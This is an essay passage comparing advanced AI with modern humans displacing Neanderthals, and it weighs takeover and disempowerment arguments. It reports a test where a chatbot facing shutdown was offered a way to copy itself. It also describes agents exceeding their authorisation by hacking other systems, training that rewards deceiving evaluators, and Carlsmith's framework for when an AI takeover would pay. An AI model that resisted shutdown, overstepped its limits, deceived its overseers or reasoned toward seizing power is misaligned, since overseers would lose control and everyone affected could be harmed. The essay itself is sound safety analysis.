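An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy it would otherwise collect.

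Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that nobody gives up even a small amount without a motive. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Offering him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't work either, since he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade with an AI for their sunlight only if they used it to make something that the AI couldn't make for itself with less sunlight.

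The AI could also lose more than the calculation suggests. The gap in that calculation has to follow the Earth around the Sun. A permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times as much. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. The Earth is also the nearest source of materials for an AI that starts here, so leaving it untouched could delay the AI's expansion.

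Several people who discussed Yudkowsky's argument thought that an AI might have a motive to let people survive. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or roughly 0.1 percent of his wealth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care at least slightly about what happens to us. If an AI devoted a millionth of its resources to human survival, that would be more than 2,000 times what the moving gap requires.

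However, slight concern for people might not be enough, because an AI could also care slightly about countless other things. It might also value a distorted version of humanity and replace us with that. Others replied that people have a special claim on an AI's attention because they already exist and created it, so it would have to decide what to do with them.

Yudkowsky could accept much of this, because he argued only that the size of the Solar System gives an AI no reason to spare us. An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large Solar System to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AIs would want people to live.

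Barnett argued in the same discussion that self-interest could give an AI a reason to spare people. He had said in the debate over the Neanderthals that an AI that attacked people would suffer losses and turn others against it. Another commenter suggested that an AI might spare us to show other AIs, perhaps alien ones, that it could be trusted. A third doubted that this would work, because other AIs might not see harming people as betraying a partner.

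These reasons for sparing people would be strongest at different times. Trade and the fear of resistance matter most early on, while AIs still need human workers, factories and consent. Sparing the Earth would mean giving up a tiny share of their resources only once AIs could collect energy throughout the Solar System. In between, AIs might no longer need people but still get most of their energy and materials from the Earth, and leaving us enough to live on would mean giving up far more than a billionth of what they had.

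## How does AI differ from a rival species?

People build AI, can regulate it, and have argued about its dangers for years, whereas Neanderthals didn't create modern humans and, as far as anyone knows, shared no laws with them and had no warning of their arrival. Most of these differences make AI look less dangerous than the comparison with Neanderthals suggests, but some make it look more dangerous.

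| Difference | Modern humans and Neanderthals | AI and people | Danger to the weaker side, compared with the Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolved separately | People design, train and select AIs | Lower, if training works as intended |
| Institutions | No known shared laws | Laws, markets and property already exist | Lower, while people can enforce the rules |
| Warning | None that we know of | People can decide what to build | Lower, if people act together |
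| Numbers | Perhaps 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals | 8 billion people | Lower for extinction, but not for loss of control |
| Gap in ability | Uncertain, perhaps small | Could become very large | Higher |
| Interbreeding | Happened | Impossible | Higher, unless culture counts as inheritance |
| Basic needs | Both needed food and breathable air | AI needs neither | Higher |

### Does it matter that AI didn't evolve?

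In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI has no survival instinct, and so no urge to dominate others, because it never had to evolve. Animals that failed to protect themselves left fewer descendants, whereas people copy an AI because it is useful, whether or not it protects itself. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, quotes their conclusion that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

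*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts the selection of animals with that of recent AI. Natural selection led animals to treat one another as rivals for scarce resources, which explains pecking orders and the human pursuit of wealth and status. Developers instead select AI for usefulness. According to the paper, this makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, so it tries to please its users rather than outdo them.

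This is a good reason to doubt that AI will hate us or enjoy power. But one population can displace another without either motive. In the reindeer example, modern humans eliminate the Neanderthals just by hunting well. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that most people don't particularly want to harm gorillas, yet gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals.

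An AI could also try to survive without a survival instinct. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it an email saying that the company no longer had that goal and was therefore shutting the chatbot down, and told it how it could copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, concluded that AIs "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he pointed instead to subgoals, the intermediate goals that an intelligent agent sets itself to reach a larger one.

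The test is weak evidence of an instinct, because the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the escape route. But Hinton's argument about subgoals doesn't depend on an instinct. If an AI can't finish its task after a shutdown, avoiding the shutdown helps it finish. Zador and LeCun's point about evolution doesn't rule this out.

AIs may also face a form of natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that many developers will make AIs with different features, and that competition will determine which features become common. It warns that this competition can favour "selfish" features, which help AIs spread at our expense. For example, an AI might help its developers build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. Companies would want these successors, but people would have less control over them.

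Whether such features spread depends on how often people notice and reject them. Suppose AIs that exceed their instructions get more work done, so their numbers grow by 10 percent relative to obedient AIs with each new generation of models. If they start as 1 percent of all AIs, they become the majority after 49 generations. But they become rarer if people detect and withdraw more than about 9 percent of them in each generation (1 − 1/1.1). Users' choices therefore protect people only against faults that users can see and care about.

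Barnett thinks AIs will be closer to us than a rival species would be, because people will train them on human writing and choose the ones they trust. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked other effective altruists for their best case that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the replies, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described how training could go wrong. He imagined AIs that learn from the equivalent of 100 million years of text and then go through intensive training that rewards results. If the people judging those results make mistakes, the training favours AIs that are good at tricking them.

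Greenblatt considered this scenario somewhat worse than what he expects. Barnett replied that evolution and human upbringing also reward deception, and that he expects people to test for the worst forms of it in AI and find ways around them. Greenblatt didn't strongly disagree with either point. He was mainly concerned that such training would make AIs pursue reward ruthlessly in general, and Barnett was sceptical of the strong version of that claim.

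We also can't tell whether a newly trained AI would seek power by counting the goals it could have. Some writers argue that it probably would, because most goals would give it reason to. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith repeats a reply he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that doesn't mean a carmaker will fail. Carlsmith thinks it's an open question whether developers can shape an AI's motives precisely enough.

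In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. So selection for usefulness doesn't reliably produce obedience. But the agents were apparently trying to do well on tests that people had set, not gathering resources for a population of their own. OpenAI also paused some training and reportedly held back a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits, whereas no one was selecting modern humans for the Neanderthals' benefit.

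### How wide could the gap in ability become?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. He adds that this control may not be enough to produce the results they want.

He also argues that AI could surpass us by far more than modern humans surpassed Neanderthals, if they did at all. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about 2 billion times, or roughly ten million times as often. Each tick accomplishes very little, so a computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, but these differences suggest that AI needn't share the limits of human brains.

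The gap could also grow quickly. Neanderthals never faced a rival whose mental abilities could improve noticeably within a few years, as AI's could. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes two feedback loops that could speed up progress: AI tools can help researchers build better AI tools, and profits from AI can pay for more research. Either loop could weaken if each improvement became harder than the last.

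### When would a takeover be worth it to an AI?

Even a very capable AI might have no reason to take over. In his framework, Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions that an AI has to meet before it would rationally try:

- **Planning:** it can make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it considers plans that involve taking over.
- **Motives:** it cares about results in the world, and over a long enough period. An AI with five minutes to fetch coffee can't use world domination to fetch it.
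- **Incentives:** its best plan for taking over looks better to it than its best peaceful plan.

Carlsmith expects developers to build many AIs that roughly meet the first two, because good assistants need to plan and get results. The third is much less certain. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates the third with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50 percent chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she would value the money while living on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison.

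We can write the same comparison for an AI. Taking over is worthwhile only if

*p* × (*G* − *C*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the value to the AI of having taken over, and *C* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. *F* is the value of a failed attempt, and *B* is the value of the best peaceful plan. The AI therefore needs a chance of success greater than

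(*B* − *F*)/(*G* − *C* − *F*)

The next table sets *G* at 100 and uses invented numbers for the rest.

| The AI's situation | *B* | *C* | *F* | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one paperclip and is nearly sure it has one | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Gets much of what it wants peacefully | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, but strongly dislikes lying and killing | 60 | 30 | 0 | 86% |
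| The same, and also dreads failure | 60 | 30 | −100 | 94% |
| Gets almost nothing peacefully | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The first row is based on an example from Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking its work. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside. Even a 1 percent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make the attempt a bad idea.

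He concludes that the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that taking over would be very easy, and possible in many different ways. Any small benefit would then be enough to motivate a takeover, because the AI could ignore the risk of failure and find a method it didn't object to. An AI that refused to lie, for instance, might find a way to mislead people that it didn't classify as lying.

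If taking over is difficult for an AI, people have more ways to prevent it. Besides influencing the AI's motives, they can limit its options or offer it a better peaceful alternative. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies reduce both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft hard to get away with.

One commenter on the framework was more pessimistic, thinking that AIs would place almost no value on the best peaceful plan because their values would hardly overlap with ours. That is the situation in the table's last row. The commenter also expected such AIs to choose plans that look harmless but gradually shift power to them.

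Barnett argued nearly the opposite. As AIs become stronger, they can take over more easily, but they may also be able to get more by peaceful means. An AI that could lawfully acquire 99 percent of the world's resources would have little to gain from fighting for the rest. But that would leave people with only 1 percent, so Barnett's argument is more reassuring about war than about competition.

Carlsmith's framework is also a better guide to deliberate takeover than to what probably happened to the Neanderthals. Bands of modern humans could have replaced them over thousands of years through ordinary choices about where to hunt and camp, without ever deciding to do so. Carlsmith acknowledges that some AI takeovers might begin with AIs seeking only a little more freedom or a few more resources. The framework therefore weakens the case for a sudden AI revolt more than it weakens the comparison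 with competing species.

### Could laws and trade protect people?

In the 2023 discussion, Barnett asked readers to imagine that people had brought back the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society. As their numbers grew, it became clear that they could defeat everyone else if they united. Barnett still doubted that we would die out, at least in the near to medium term. The Neanderthals might have substantially different values from ours, but he thought they would have several reasons not to kill us. He wanted anyone who predicted extinction, by Neanderthals or by AI, to explain specifically how it would happen.

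Greenblatt agreed that extinction was unlikely even if AIs took over, but he called a takeover "reasonably likely" and later put the chance at perhaps 25 percent. By takeover, he meant a coup or revolution in which AIs broke the law or got around the normal ways of transferring power. He wasn't very worried about Neanderthals taking over. Barnett pointed out that his own answer had been about extinction, so the two disagreed less than they first seemed to.

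The thought experiment is useful because it puts Neanderthals in a common society with modern humans, which the real Neanderthals probably lacked. But it leaves out how fast AIs could multiply. A million resurrected Neanderthals increasing by 3 percent a year would take about 300 years to reach 8 billion, while a million AIs doubling every year would take 13. Courts and parliaments would have a much better chance of adapting to the slower growth.

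The resurrected Neanderthals would also need the same air, water and farms as everyone else. Poisoning a river would hurt them too, whereas AIs could damage the environment we depend on without harming themselves.

Like Barnett, Bales thinks AIs might gain more from trade than from war, partly because people could ally with some AIs against others. He adds that trade can discourage war by giving each side something to lose.

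Whether trade makes war less likely depends on how many trading partners there are. Bales cites a study which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each partner becomes easier to replace. AIs that mostly traded with one another would lose little if they stopped trading with people. A world with several AIs would therefore give people more possible allies but might make trade with people less valuable to each AI.

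The law could also fail to protect people without anyone breaking it. One of Barnett's critics imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor that boil the oceans and kill nearly everyone as a side effect. Barnett replied that he would call this violent and unlawful. The critic suggested replacing the bribes with legal lobbying, and noted that people don't usually call pollution violent. The example is extreme, but the criticism is fair. Laws protect people only while people can influence which laws are passed and whether they are enforced, and gradual disempowerment could remove that influence.

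### Neanderthals had no warning

Unlike Neanderthals, who couldn't decide whether modern humans should exist, people can delay advanced AI, test it, limit what it controls or choose not to build it. This is probably the most important difference in our favour, but it only helps if people use these options.

Barnett considers it extremely likely that people will take precautions with AI. He compared AI safety to the safety of future spacecraft, which he doesn't expect society to neglect, although he thought AI deserved more attention now. Another participant, Karthik Tadepalli, asked what would follow if people took precautions partly because of the warnings. In that case, expecting society to prevent a catastrophe wouldn't be a reason to stop warning about one. Barnett thought people would eventually have acted without the warnings.

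People who see the same danger can also disagree about what to do. Greenblatt suggested that someone who cares mainly about the very long-term future should keep delaying AI until another year of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Barnett would go ahead sooner. He assigned these rough values to four outcomes, and said that he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers:

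| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI that shares our values | 100 | 50 |
| AI that doesn't | 15 | 25 |

On these numbers, Barnett should prefer to build AI tomorrow if it has more than a 41 percent chance of sharing our values, even if waiting a century would make that certain. (At 41 percent, the expected value is 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15, or about 50.) He puts a low value on waiting because he cares more about the people, relationships and values that exist now than about the human species, and much of that will be gone in 100 years. Someone who valued success in a century as much as success tomorrow would reach a very different conclusion.

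People who agreed to wait would still need others to do the same. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Agreements and laws could improve those odds by making the decisions less independent.

Foresight may also be less useful against AI than against other dangers. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI with goals that conflict with ours might anticipate our precautions and work around them. The best time to act is therefore before anyone builds such an AI, when people know least about how it will behave.

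### Would anything of us survive in AI?

Some Neanderthal DNA survives in people today. Some people, including Altman and Barnett, have therefore suggested that merging with AI would be the best outcome for humanity. But people and AIs can't have children together, so any merger would have to happen some other way.

The closest existing parallel to AI is probably culture. AIs learn from human writing and acquire much of our language and knowledge, and perhaps some of our values. Barnett says he might identify more with an intelligent AI copy of himself, trained on his personal data, than with the human species. He says he wouldn't necessarily object to giving such a copy power, even at the expense of people.

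Greenblatt thought it matters what the copy would do with its power, not whether Barnett identifies with it. He quoted Christiano's warning against thinking of AIs simply as our children, since we could just as accurately compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe, maximising something like profit, without valuing anything its founders cared about.

Inheriting a trait doesn't guarantee that it will last. Natural selection removed many Neanderthal gene variants soon after Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. Later training could similarly remove human values that an AI had learned from our writing if those values made the AI less successful. But developers could try to preserve those values, which nobody could do for Neanderthal genes.

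A merger with AI could still end humanity as a distinct population. The Neanderthals may have disappeared partly through absorption into our species, and although living people carry some of their DNA, Neanderthals have no say in what happens now. Whether a similar future for us would be a loss depends on what people want to preserve. Those who care about knowledge or conscious experience might accept it, but those who care about human bodies, families and self-government probably wouldn't.

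### Extinction and loss of control

Today's human population is at least 100,000 times as large as the Neanderthal population probably was, which makes us much harder to eliminate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone. The team started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for that, and tested it against three threats:

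- **Nuclear war:** even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease:** a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change:** carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

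Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994 percent of the world's 8 billion people to leave only 5,000. His team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. In their view, an AI would fail unless it aimed for extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people both to help it and to hide what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed.

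The first requirement makes this a poor test of the comparison with the Neanderthals, because competition can eliminate a population without anyone intending it. Vermeer stresses that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. But the AIs in the ocean example weren't trying to kill anyone, and a slow loss of land and food could eliminate a population without a single deadly disaster. If the human population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would fall from 8 billion to 5,000 in about 1,400 years. People would have a long time to respond, if they still had the power to.

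People could lose that power without dying out. Bales leaves extinction aside and distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** AIs have illegitimate power over what people do.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

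None of these follows automatically when AIs become powerful. Bales distinguishes power *over* others from power *to* achieve things. If a researcher gets rich by curing cancer, the researcher can do more, but so can the patients. AIs could also become more powerful without making people less powerful. The danger is greater if they gain power by taking scarce resources, or use it to make the world less suitable for people.

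Bales also argues that AIs would have most reason to control people when they were moderately capable. Weak AIs couldn't control us, and extremely capable ones might not need our labour or be threatened by our resistance. But the most capable AIs could still take the resources we need if they had large, open-ended goals, and they would have one less reason to keep us alive if they didn't need our labour.

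In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave us alone because they care slightly about us, or because our weapons deter them from attacking. Humanity would be safe from extinction and incapacitation but would have no say in most of what happened afterwards. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

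Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI's abilities and goals. The case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are right, but Bales thinks the evidence for them is speculative and is sceptical that AIs will take over. However, loss of control requires less than extinction does, because AIs wouldn't have to reach every isolated community or keep operating after society collapsed. Our large population, one of our main advantages over the Neanderthals, therefore protects us much less against loss of control than against extinction.
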